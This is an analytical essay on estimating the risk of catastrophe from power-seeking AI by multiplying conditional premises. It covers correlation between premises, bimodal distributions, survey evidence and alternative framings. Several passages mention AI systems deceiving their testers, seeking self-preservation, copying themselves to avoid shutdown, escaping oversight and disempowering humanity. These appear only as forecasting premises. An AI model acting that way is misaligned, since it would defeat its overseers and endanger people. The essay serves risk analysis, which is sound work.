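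The simple mean shows the effect of correlation much better than the geometric mean does. Froolow converted each total into odds, p/(1−p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back into a probability. The geometric mean of a set of products equals the product of the factors' geometric means, however the factors are paired, so shuffling would leave a geometric mean of probabilities unchanged. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so shuffling changes the geometric mean of odds only because some of the totals are large. The small rise from 1.6% to 2.3% therefore does not show that the correlation is small.

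Froolow multiplied the average answers to his six questions and got 9.7%, almost exactly the simple mean of his mixed totals, as expected mathematically. Keeping each person's answers together raises the mean to 17.3%, or 1.8 times as much. The ratio is similar for Carlsmith's nine reviewers, at 2.

The critic who introduced Aida and Bjorn suspected that someone who is hopeful about one stage is hopeful about most of them, a tendency Froolow called a "general factor of optimism". Froolow replied with his own correlation matrix, which showed more correlation than he would expect by chance, most of it positive. He accepted this as some evidence for the factor, but most of the correlation seemed to involve the step about alignment difficulty. He expected his argument to hold because he had already tested a version of his model with some steps merged, and low-risk results were still common.

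That reply addresses how common low totals are much better than it addresses the mean, because comparing 9.6% with 17.3% measures the combined effect of all the correlations, whichever steps they involve. If alignment difficulty accounts for most of the correlations, that would fit the view that it affects several other premises. It would fit less well with Carlsmith's view that the ease of alignment has little to do with how well society responds.

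### Clusters of belief among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides more recent evidence from a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about a tenth replied.

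People who thought catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others tended to believe both that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

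The statements about goals and off switches are fairly close to Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5. Most of the respondents do not work on AI safety, so the pattern is not confined to readers of a few forums. But the respondents rated each statement separately, without supposing that any of the others were true. Someone who expects AI to be a tool without goals has an obvious reason to think that people could switch it off, but might be much less confident of that if they supposed that AI had goals. Correct conditional credences already account for that kind of link.

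Some of the correlation may also come from who took part. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, most of them from a single fellowship, and they disagreed much more strongly than the others with the statements that the risks are overstated and that AIs can always be turned off. Based on the group averages, that difference alone would create a correlation of about 0.15 between the two statements, even if they were unrelated within each group. The correlations in Field's network start at 0.25.

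The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly from relaxed to worried, so the network does not show that they fall into two separate camps.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

All these figures describe how people differ from each other. The correction for correlated uncertainty concerns what a single forecaster is unsure about. Answers can be strongly correlated across people even when each person's own uncertainties are not correlated at all, and vice versa.

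Suppose nine copies of the two-world forecaster fill in the reviewers' form, all writing 40%, 65% and 40% for premises 3 to 5. Their answers don't vary, so they show no correlation between people, yet each copy thinks all three premises are much more likely in the hard world. Now suppose nine other people disagree sharply, but each is certain how hard alignment is and how well society will respond. Their answers could be strongly correlated even though none of them has any correlated uncertainty.

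So the gap between 5.6% and 11.2% is no reason to double Carlsmith's 5%, or any other individual's product. It matters to people who combine other people's estimates. They should average the totals, because averaging each premise first ignores that the same people gave the high answers.

The disagreement is still some evidence that an individual forecaster's uncertainties about the premises are correlated. A forecaster who thinks that Kokotajlo or Garfinkel might well be right about AI in general is uncertain between two worldviews that differ on several premises at once. How much this matters depends on how seriously the forecaster takes each worldview.

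### Other reasons why answers might be correlated

The way people entered the samples could have produced some of the correlation. If Open Philanthropy invited some reviewers because they were known to be very worried, those reviewers would have given high answers throughout, since a total above 40% requires every premise to be above 40%. Well-known sceptics would tend to have at least one very low answer. Choosing people from both ends can make answers correlated in the sample even if they are unrelated among experts generally. Froolow's respondents were self-selected, and he suspected that people who already found AI worrying were more likely to have become experts.

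Anchoring could also explain the correlations, because the reviewers had read Carlsmith's report and some of their answers match his exactly. Aschenbrenner gave premises 2, 3 and 4 the same 80%, 40% and 65% as Carlsmith, and Garfinkel and Tarsney also gave 80% for premise 2 (incentives). Carlsmith's numbers are below the nine reviewers' averages on premises 3 and 5 and above them on premises 2 and 4. Reviewers who stayed close to his numbers would therefore tend to create positive correlations within those two pairs, which are the two that stood out. But anchoring is probably not the main cause, at least for premises 3 and 5, because Thorstad, Kokotajlo and Anon 1 contribute most to that correlation and their answers to those premises are far from Carlsmith's.

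Reviewers' answers could also be correlated because they forgot to assume that the earlier premises were true. Suppose two reviewers agree that premise 4 is 60% likely if premise 3 is true, but give premise 3 itself 10% and 80%. If both forget the condition, and premise 4 cannot be true without premise 3, they will answer 6% and 48% for premise 4. Their answers to the two premises will look correlated even though they hold the same conditional view. Something like this may have happened with the second anonymous reviewer, whose tiny answer to premise 6 is marked in the reviewers' table as a possible misreading. That person is not among the nine reviewers with complete answers, and Thorstad at least seems to have remembered the condition, since he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 4 at 30%.

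Differences in interpretation can hide a correlation as well as create one. A reviewer who counts only severe misalignment will give premise 3 a lower probability but should give premise 4, conditional on premise 3, a higher one. Garfinkel read premise 3 in roughly this way. Froolow's respondents also understood "alignment" differently, and only some assumed that no other disaster would come first.

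### What better data would look like

A larger sample would help estimate the correlation between people, since detecting a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 people. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* links to more data, a public spreadsheet of answers from 21 superforecasters who first worked in isolation. Anyone could compare the product of their averages with the average of their products, after deciding how to treat missing answers. Working alone kept them from copying one another, but they too were reviewing Carlsmith's report, so a new survey should include a group who have not seen his numbers.

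No number of single answers would reveal what each person is uncertain about. Some of Froolow's respondents told him that they could not answer accurately with one number because their views had two peaks, and his form gave them no way to enter that. A better survey would ask each person to:

1. describe two or three worlds that differ in some shared factor, such as how hard misalignment is to detect, and say how likely each one is;
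2. give a credence for every premise in each world, supposing the earlier premises;
3. say how likely each world is again after supposing premise 3, and once more after supposing premise 4.

The first two sets of answers determine what the weights in the third should be, so any mismatch would show how well people update. Respondents should also give the ordinary six conditional credences before answering any of these questions. If the product of a respondent's six credences is well below the weighted average of their totals in the different worlds, the product has probably left out some of the correlation.

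## Whether correlated premises make the total bimodal

A distribution with two separate peaks is bimodal. Shared factors link the premises, and this correlation spreads out the possible totals. It produces two peaks, one near zero and another at high risk, only if the shared factor is close to an either-or question or the spread is enormous. For example, someone who thinks that either the optimists or the pessimists are right about AI has two totals in mind, and the average of the two may be a figure that neither side would accept.

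### Why independent doubts pile up near zero

If a forecaster is unsure about every premise but the doubts are unrelated, the possible totals will not lie evenly around their average. Multiplying by a very low credence can divide the total by ten or a hundred, while multiplying by a very high one can at best leave it unchanged. For example, four credences of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a credence of 100% in the sixth premise can't raise that.

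Froolow's survey is a clear case. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the first version of his essay, the typical answers to his six questions (averaged on the log-odds scale) run from 57% to 97% and multiply to 18.7%. But just over half of the 5,000 totals he got by mixing different people's answers were below 3%, so he claims the risk is probably that low. About 5% of the totals were 50% or higher, which helped keep the mean at 9.6%.

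Froolow checked that the method alone does not create low totals. When he let each of Carlsmith's credences vary by no more than 1% and multiplied random draws from those ranges, he got almost the same total every time, so the low totals come from the large disagreements in the survey. They also depend heavily on a few extreme answers. When he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7% and many of the lowest totals disappeared.

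Low totals are common even without mixing different people's answers. Four of Carlsmith's nine complete reviewers have products below 3%.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) had used the same method on estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Astronomers often make these estimates with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets where life begins. If there are thousands of detectable civilisations, it is very strange that humanity has seen no sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

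The paper uses a simple example to show how multiplying single estimates can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages of 0.1 gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median is only about nine, because a few draws with very large numbers pull the mean up.

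Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern with real estimates. They drew each factor of the Drake equation at random from the values in the published literature, and got a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance that the expected number is below one. With their own judgments of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million and the median 0.32. So an empty galaxy should not be surprising, even though the mean is in the millions.

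### How much correlation widens the spread

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate with logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose there are n premises, the logarithm of each has the same variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair. There are n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, so

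variance of the log total = nv + n(n − 1)rv = nv(1 + (n − 1)r).

With six premises and a correlation of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 3.5, so the standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.9, times as large as it would be without correlation.

In the table, each of the six premises has an invented median of 60% and a standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 1.5, so it typically ranges from 40% to 90%. The median total is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, in every row.

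| Correlation between premises | Standard deviation, compared with no correlation | Typical range of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.7% to 13% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.1% to 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.7% to 30% |
| 1 | 2.4 times | 0.4% to 53% |

(A typical range is one standard deviation either side of the median, which covers about two thirds of a bell curve.)

The formula gives a rough idea of how correlated a set of answers is, although real premises don't all have the same variance (few people doubt premise 6 as much as premise 3). For the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave complete answers, the log totals have about twice the variance they would have if the answers were unrelated. Thorstad's answers are so extreme that they would dominate the calculation. The doubled variance corresponds to an r of about 0.2, which covers only disagreement between people.

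The mean total rises down the table because the medians stay fixed while the spread grows. A forecaster whose conditional credences already allow for shared factors starts with the right mean. If that forecaster's estimate is 5% with a wide spread, most of the possible totals must lie below 5%, with a few far above it.

### When a wide distribution has two peaks

The six conditional credences and their product don't determine the shape of the distribution. The two-world example has two peaks, at 16.1% and 0.4%, with a mean of 5.1%. But a forecaster who believes in no shared factor could give the same six credences and get 5.1% in every world.

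The example has two peaks because it allows only two worlds. A more realistic forecaster would also be unsure about the total within each world, and enough of this uncertainty would merge the peaks. Suppose the totals in each world follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, with the same standard deviation in both. With weights of 30% and 70%, the centres must be at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart for there to be two peaks. They are 3.9 apart in log-odds in the example, so the standard deviation must be below about 1.4. At that limit, the typical range would be about 4% to 45% in the hard world and 0.1% to 1.6% in the easy one. The total can therefore have two peaks even with a good deal of uncertainty within each world, provided there are two kinds of world with few in between.

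Many shared factors, though, vary continuously. Take-off could last a week, a year or twenty years, and alignment could be a little harder or a lot harder than people expect. Such a factor can still produce two peaks, but only if the spread is very large.

To see how large, let p be the total and let x be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with centre m and standard deviation s. The height of the curve for p itself is then proportional to

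exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²)) / (p(1 − p)).

The division by p(1 − p) comes from changing the axis from log-odds to probability. Moving from −7 to −6 in log-odds changes p by less than 0.2 percentage points, so all the weight in that interval falls in a narrow strip, which makes the curve taller there. The same happens close to 100%.

Peaks and dips occur where the slope is zero. Taking the logarithm of the height, differentiating it and setting the result to zero gives

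x = m + s²(2p − 1).

With a median of 50%, m is zero and p = 50% always solves this equation. Near that point, 2p − 1 is about x/2, so the right side changes s²/2 times as fast as the left. If the variance s² is 2 or less, the two sides are equal only at 50%, and the curve has a single peak there. If s² is above 2, the right side is steeper at 50% but levels off, since 2p − 1 can't exceed 1, so the two sides are equal again once above 50% and once below. The curve then peaks at those two points and dips at 50%. A variance of 2 means a typical range of roughly 20% to 80%.

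A lower median requires more spread. The equation can also be written as m = x − s²(2p − 1). When s² is above 2, the right side rises, falls and rises again as x increases, so it equals m three times only if m lies between its two turning points. These are at 2p − 1 = ±k, where k = √(1 − 2/s²). Substituting them back gives the condition for two peaks:

|m| < s²k − ln((1 + k)/(1 − k)).

For a median of 5%, m is ln(5/95), or −2.94, and the condition holds when s is above about 2.5. At s = 2.5, the typical range is roughly 0.4% to 40%.

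The lower peak is then at about 0.01%, and the upper one first appears at about 91%. The distribution has a mean of about 17%, so it could not belong to someone whose total is 5%. For a smooth factor to produce two peaks and a mean of 5.1%, the standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 and the median about 0.3%. A forecaster with that distribution would think the risk is almost certainly tiny, but that there is a small chance that catastrophe is nearly inevitable.

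The six invented premises in the table don't reach the threshold even with a correlation of 1, because the log total then has a standard deviation of 2.4. (Logarithms and log-odds are nearly the same while the total is small.) Carlsmith's estimates, 1% with low-end inputs and 40% with high-end ones, also fall short. Their midpoint on the log-odds scale is 7.6%, and each end is 2.1 away from it, but two peaks with that midpoint would need a standard deviation of about 2.4. Treating his range as one standard deviation either side is already generous, since all six premises have to be at their extremes together to produce either end.

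The number of peaks also depends on the choice of axis. On a log-odds axis, each of these smooth distributions has a single peak, because the derivation started from a bell curve. Two peaks in a chart of possible totals may disappear on the other axis, so checking both is useful.

### How two peaks can arise without correlation

Sandberg and colleagues treated the seven factors as independent, so correlation cannot explain why their distribution for the number of civilisations looks like two overlapping bell curves on a logarithmic scale. They trace this shape to one factor, the share of habitable planets where life begins.

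Their uncertainty about how fast life begins is smooth but extremely wide, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around a median of one event per planet. If the rate is much higher than that, almost every habitable planet has life, whether the rate is ten or ten billion. If it is much lower, the share of planets with life shrinks toward zero. Smooth uncertainty about the rate therefore puts most of the probability on either nearly all habitable planets having life or almost none.

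A shared factor in AI risk could work the same way if it had a threshold. For example, if AI systems can reliably deceive their testers, the margin by which they succeed may hardly matter. If they can't, people may catch nearly all the dangerous ones before deployment. A forecaster might spread probability smoothly over how good the systems and the tests will be, and still expect one of two very different outcomes.

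A worldview can also be close to an either-or question. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith offered Soares an argument with two parts: that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, who expect catastrophe in that case, are right. Someone who thinks they must be either broadly right or badly wrong will have a distribution of totals with two peaks. There will be many totals in between if that person instead thinks they may be right about alignment but too gloomy about governments.

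### What a spread of totals means for one person

It is not obvious what it means for one person to have a distribution of totals. If a forecaster is 30% confident that the risk is 16.1% and 70% confident that it is 0.4%, the forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 5.1%. Saying also that "there is a 30% probability that my probability is 16.1%" seems to add nothing.

Carlsmith told Soares that he does not like assigning subjective probabilities to his subjective probabilities, such as being 50% sure that his own probability is above 80%. He suggested instead saying where his view would end up if he thought about the question for longer. He makes the same suggestion in a footnote to his report, specifying six more months of thought.

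On this reading, the distribution is a forecast of the forecaster's own later credence. Its mean must equal the present credence, but its width depends on how much further work or evidence the forecaster has in mind. Six more months of reading might move someone from 5% to 3% or 8%. Seeing how the first APS systems behave could move the same person to 1% or 40%.

The distribution can also describe how the total would change if the forecaster learned one particular fact, such as whether misalignment is easy to detect. The two-world example is of this kind. Here, too, the shape depends on which fact the forecaster learns. If the fact is whether the catastrophe happens, the forecaster has a 5.1% chance of moving to 100% and a 94.9% chance of moving to 0%. Anyone with a 5.1% total would have this distribution, which is as bimodal as a distribution can be. A reader of Froolow's essay made the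 same point about a coin. You can divide the possible worlds into those where it is certain to land heads and those where it is certain to land tails, or you can say that the chance of heads is 50% in every world.

A claim that someone's total is bimodal is incomplete until that person says what they would have to learn to arrive at one peak or the other.

Carlsmith gives a range of 1% to 40% but does not say how likely the two ends are, so the range is not a distribution in either sense. The ends can't be equally likely, because his average would then be 20.5%, not 5.1%. If they were the only two possibilities, a mean of 5.1% would give the 40% end a weight of about one in ten. He says that variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying, and it does matter more for the mean. Moving one percentage point of weight from the 1% end to the 40% end raises the mean by 0.39 percentage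 points.

### When only the mean matters

When the risk of a single event differs between possible worlds, its overall probability is the mean across them. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk in every world and cost the same in each. It would lower a total of 5.1% to 4.6% whether 5.1% is the risk in every world or the average of two very different worlds, so someone deciding whether the measure is worth its cost can ignore the spread.

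This is a problem for the headline figure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, where Froolow gives the geometric mean, 1.6%, as his best estimate of the risk. The mixed totals of 50% or higher alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability, which is already more than 1.6%. Anyone who accepts the 5,000 totals as a description of their own uncertainty should put the risk at the simple mean, 9.6%.

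Froolow later told a critic that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that his main point was about the shape of the distribution. His claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% is compatible with a mean several times higher.

The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns billions of stars that share the same unknown factors. If those factors make life unlikely to begin, they do so around every star, so an average of 100 civilisations per galaxy is compatible with a 21% chance that there are none. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the average number of catastrophes equals the probability of one, and a low median does not reduce it.

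### When the spread matters too

The spread matters if people can find out which world they are in before they act. Suppose, using invented figures, that a long pause in AI development would halve the risk but do as much harm as a 2-percentage-point increase in the probability of catastrophe. If the risk is 5.1% in every world, the pause lowers it by about 2.6 points, which slightly outweighs the harm, so the pause is barely worthwhile.

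In the two-world example the average gain is the same, but the pause gains 8.1 points in the hard world and only 0.2 in the easy one. Finding out first which world it is, and pausing only in the hard one, raises the expected net benefit from 0.6 to 1.8 points, so a reliable test would be worth 1.3 points (calculated before rounding). The test would be worth nothing to a forecaster whose estimate is 5.1% in every world.

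Froolow's practical advice is much sounder than his 1.6% estimate. He recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and prepare a separate plan for each case, because a plan for the average risk may suit neither. He thinks it might be worth giving up many of AI's economic benefits to prevent a disaster in a high-risk world. In a low-risk one, he thinks governments could treat AI much as they now treat natural pandemics, doing fairly little until there is an outbreak.

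The spread can also change how much good a measure does. A measure that reduces the odds of catastrophe by the same factor everywhere lowers the probability most when the probability is near 50%. Halving the odds lowers a 50% risk to 33%, a reduction of 17 points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the mean is still 50%, but halving the odds lowers the mean by less than one point, because humanity is either fairly safe already or almost certain to fail. The difference may be small at lower totals. Halving the odds lowers the risk by 2.5 points if it is 5.1% in every world, and by 2.3 points on average in the two-world example.

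How much more a funder should do about AI risk may therefore depend on the shape of the distribution as well as the total. To judge this, the funder needs a description of the world behind each possible total and of what the measure would change there.

### Two peaks in a group and in a person

A group's estimates can have two peaks even if no member's own probability distribution does. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to work out why they disagreed about AI. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes a "concerned" group and a "sceptical" group of 11 each. By the end, the median concerned participant put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

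The organisers had recruited the participants because they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism community. People with middling views had little chance of being chosen, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% isn't evidence that experts in general fall into two camps. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, who were not split into two sides, the totals are spread fairly evenly. Apart from Thorstad's 0.00002%, they run from 0.4% to 43.5%, and none is more than about four and a half times the next one down.

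We also can't tell from the two groups' estimates whether any member's own probability distribution has two peaks. The median sceptic might report 0.12% because they think the risk is about that high however things turn out, or because they see a 0.6% chance that the concerned group is right and almost no risk otherwise.

The best direct evidence about individuals comes from Froolow's respondents, some of whom told him that their answers were bimodal. He does not report how many said this or what divided their two peaks. They were also describing their answers to particular questions, not their totals. If a person has two peaks on one premise and is unsure about the other five, their total could easily have only one peak.

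The project is more useful as a description of two worldviews. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Such general beliefs affect many premises at once. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so its timing was not the main disagreement.

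Someone who can't decide between the two groups might give the concerned view a weight of 25% and the sceptical view 75%. Their total would be

25% × 20% + 75% × 0.12% = 5.1%,

which happens to match Carlsmith's product, although his covers only power-seeking AI and ends in 2070. This person really does have two peaks, at least about what they would believe if they learned which group was right.

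Further thought might not take them to either peak, however. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the question and the concerned group 31, and they could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that arguments in the project had not caused their changes. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

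People with firm views may change their minds less easily than someone who is undecided. Still, these results suggest that a person's uncertainty about which worldview is right could have two widely separated peaks, while their uncertainty about what they will think in six months covers only a narrow range. Knowing the right worldview would then be very valuable, but there may be no quick way to find out which it is.

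### What to report

A forecaster whose premises share one main factor should report the total for each worldview, the weight on each, and the overall total. The two-world forecaster would describe each world and report 16.1% with a weight of 30%, 0.4% with a weight of 70%, and 5.1% overall. The weights must be the forecaster's weights before supposing premises 3 to 5, because averaging the two totals with the updated weights would count the same evidence twice.

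When two worldviews can't both be right, the overall figure should be the simple weighted average of their estimates. Jaime Sevilla usually recommends the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts, but he makes an exception for models whose assumptions exclude each other.

Readers can then apply their own weights. Someone who accepts both totals gets 9.8% if they think the hard world is 60% likely, and 2.0% if they think it is 10% likely. Readers can also see whether they disagree with the forecaster about which world is real or about what would happen in it, which they couldn't learn from the 5.1% alone.

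Before reporting two worldviews, the forecaster should ask whether it would be surprising if the truth lay between them. If not, the forecaster should add a third worldview with its own credences and see how much weight it takes from the other two. Many totals that seem to have two peaks may just be wide distributions whose middle was overlooked. The forecaster should also say what evidence would shift the weights and when it might arrive, since a reader deciding whether to act now or wait needs this as much as the totals.

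## Checking the product against other estimates of the same risk

Forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to check Carlsmith's 5% against, but they can estimate the same risk in other ways and investigate any difference. A second estimate is useful only if it could have differed from the first, which rules out some of the obvious ones.

### Changing the number of premises

Soares's point about forecasters who stay near 50% is a reason to try a shorter list of premises. If a forecaster gives each of n premises a probability near 50%, the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ (1.6% for six premises, 12.5% for three), whatever the premises are about. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% is strikingly close to the geometric mean of those two products (4.4%), and worries that Carlsmith's numbers come mostly from the method.

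That match is weak evidence, because every total is fairly close to 1 in 2ⁿ for some n. Carlsmith's individual credences are more informative. If he had given every premise the same credence, it would have to be 61% in the six-premise version and about 37% in the three-premise version to produce his total. In the three-premise version, he gives 65% to timelines and 35% to alignment difficulty, so a total of 5% implies about 22% for the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity catastrophically. The three premises in the long version that correspond to that last premise multiply to 25%.

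Someone whose estimates drifted towards 50% would have given the merged premise a much higher number than 22%. But Carlsmith adjusted the two versions to agree, so a fair test needs answers to the short version from people who haven't seen the long one. A survey could randomly assign respondents the three-premise or six-premise version and compare the average overall estimates. A forecaster working alone could answer the short version first and the long one a few weeks later.

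If the totals differ, comparing the versions part by part shows where the difference comes from. For Soares, this comparison showed that he had rated one premise differently in his two versions.

Carlsmith thinks people should merge premises only up to a point. He thinks the intuitive argument has at least two separate stages, that AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and he calls three premises "pretty minimal". Reasonable people can be unsure for unrelated reasons about whether powerful AI is coming, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity will fail to cope.

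### Turning the question round

Carlsmith's appendix also has a positive version, which puts the probability that things go well at about 95%. The table shows how his 2021 credences produce that figure.

| Why there is no such catastrophe by 2070 | Contribution |
|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible | 35.0 points |
| They are feasible, but incentives to build them are weak | 13.0 |
| Incentives are strong, but premise 3 (alignment difficulty) is false | 31.2 |
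| Premise 3 is true, but there is no trillion-dollar failure | 7.3 |
| There is such a failure, but humanity keeps power | 8.1 |
| Humanity loses power, but this is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **94.9** |

Each row is the probability that a particular premise is the first to fail. The rows have to add up to 100% minus the original product, so a forecaster who calculates them from the same six credences can't discover whether they failed to condition each credence on the earlier premises.

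The positive version can reveal a framing effect if the forecaster answers it afresh, and Carlsmith says this was its main purpose. Some people give a low probability to whatever claim they are asked about because they think scepticism is a virtue. They might give 40% to "the power-seeking grows until humanity has lost power" and, a week later, 45% to "people stop it before then". The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 85%.

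Soares objects that the positive version still needs only one thing to go right. A forecaster who gives each of six ways to survive a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail will put survival at 63/64, or 98%. He therefore also wants survival written as a list of things that must *all* go right. His example requires enough time, an easy problem and a competent research community, and it comes to 22.5%.

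The two lists have different logical roles. The product of Carlsmith's six premises is a minimum for the risk. Soares's three conditions are meant to be necessary for survival, so their product is a maximum for survival, but only if humanity really does die whenever one of them is missing. Carlsmith doubted this. To allow for survival without all three, write

P(survival) = P(all three) × P(survival given all three) + P(not all three) × P(survival given not all three).

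Suppose for simplicity that humanity is certain to survive if it gets all three. With Soares's example numbers, the chance of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × s, where s is the chance of surviving if at least one is missing. The total is 22.5% if s is zero and 38% if s is 20%. For it to reach 95%, s would have to be about 94%.

So a forecaster who accepts both Soares's example numbers and Carlsmith's 5% must think that humanity would very probably survive even if something on the list went wrong. Carlsmith might well think so. He told Soares that he gives more weight to fairly favourable possibilities on many questions at once, including how easy alignment is, how fast take-off is and how well society corrects mistakes. That leaves him with substantial doubt about many premises that Soares puts above 90%, and together these doubts lower his estimate of the risk.

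Carlsmith also replied, more generally, that some claims really do need many things to happen, like his prediction about the lottery, the lightning and the shark. A forecaster should split a claim into as many parts as there are separate things it needs, and no more. He gives the example of a chief executive who announces a very specific plan for a company's success. Each added detail should make an outsider's equally detailed prediction much less likely, but it should reduce the probability of the executive's plan by less, because the executive can push for the chosen steps.

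Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but thought survival was the claim that needed many things to go right. To settle that disagreement, they have to ask what would happen without each condition, whichever format they choose.

Splitting catastrophe into a long list of alternative routes can lead forecasters to overstate the risk, just as a long list of required conditions can lead them to understate it. Suppose ten routes exclude one another and the right probability for each is 1%. A forecaster who gives each route 4%, because that sounds modest, will reach a total of 40% when the right total is 10%.

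### Asking what would make the world safe

Eli Lifland, one of the nine reviewers with complete answers, had a related complaint. He thinks forecasters should ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition" with AI, a term from strategy board games for a position from which players would feel confident of winning. His example was a world in which the major developers have agreed to slow down, safe AI systems short of APS help police the dangerous ones, and researchers make a great deal of progress on alignment.

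Carlsmith's premises, he argued, lead people to ask whether a particular system or group of systems will take over. People more easily lose sight of the fact that preventing takeover requires stopping every developer, anywhere, from deploying a system that would do so. Very high credences might therefore be justified for some premises, such as the one about high-impact failures, but people avoid them because they sound overconfident.

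Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers can build APS systems and each has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A forecaster who pictures only one typical developer will put the risk at 3%.

Correlation makes it more likely that *every* premise in a list is true, but less likely that *at least one* of several developers fails. If all 20 developers use the same alignment method, which has a 3% chance of failing for everyone, the total risk is 3%. The real figure would lie between 3% and 46%, depending on how much the developers differ in their methods and carelessness.

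Carlsmith replied that a forecast of whether humanity reaches a very good future would have to cover misuse, other disasters and mediocre outcomes, which his report leaves out. He agreed that the scenario where nobody deploys such a system is important and that he could have highlighted it more. Lifland accepted that other disasters were outside the project, but said a world can be stable enough to avoid a catastrophe without being close to ideal.

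A forecaster can use this idea without replacing the six premises. Anyone who gives a low credence to premise 4 or 5 should be able to explain what would keep even the least careful developer from causing a disaster by 2070, not just why most companies would be careful.

### Multiplying the ways survival could fail

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from survival in their 2025 paper "AI Survival Stories". They describe four ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI:

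- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper uses the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when it passes through a hole in every slice. With T, C, A and O for the four stories and "not" for failure, the risk is

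P(not T) × P(not C given not T) × P(not A given not T, not C) × P(not O given not T, not C, not A).

If each story has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, this comes to 6.25%.

A forecaster who answers 50% to four questions and multiplies the answers will get 1 in 16, or about 6%, on any subject, so this result doesn't support Carlsmith's 5%. The estimate also has the same structure as Carlsmith's, since humanity is safe if any one of the stories works, and Soares's objection applies equally to both.

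*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a reply to the paper, accepts the formula but argues that 50% is the wrong figure for the last step. Many methods of overseeing powerful AI would themselves use AI and work only if that AI is aligned, so they would be unavailable once alignment had failed. Grossi uses the paper's analogy, in which either of two boat companies might rescue a person stranded on a desert island. If the second company can learn about the castaway only from the first company's boat or from an SOS signal, a rescue by the second is less likely when the first doesn't send a boat.

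Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two kinds as equally likely. The chance that oversight works without alignment then falls from 50% to 25%, and the total risk rises to 9.4%. If he adds a third kind, methods that rely on a research ban, the chance falls to 17% and the risk rises to 10.4%.

He is right about the dependence, but his figures are doubtful. The 50% in the formula is already the chance that oversight fails *given* that alignment has failed. A forecaster who properly assumed that alignment had failed has accounted for losing the AI-based methods, so reducing the chance of success again would count that loss twice. The adjustment is right only for someone who chose 50% without considering the condition.

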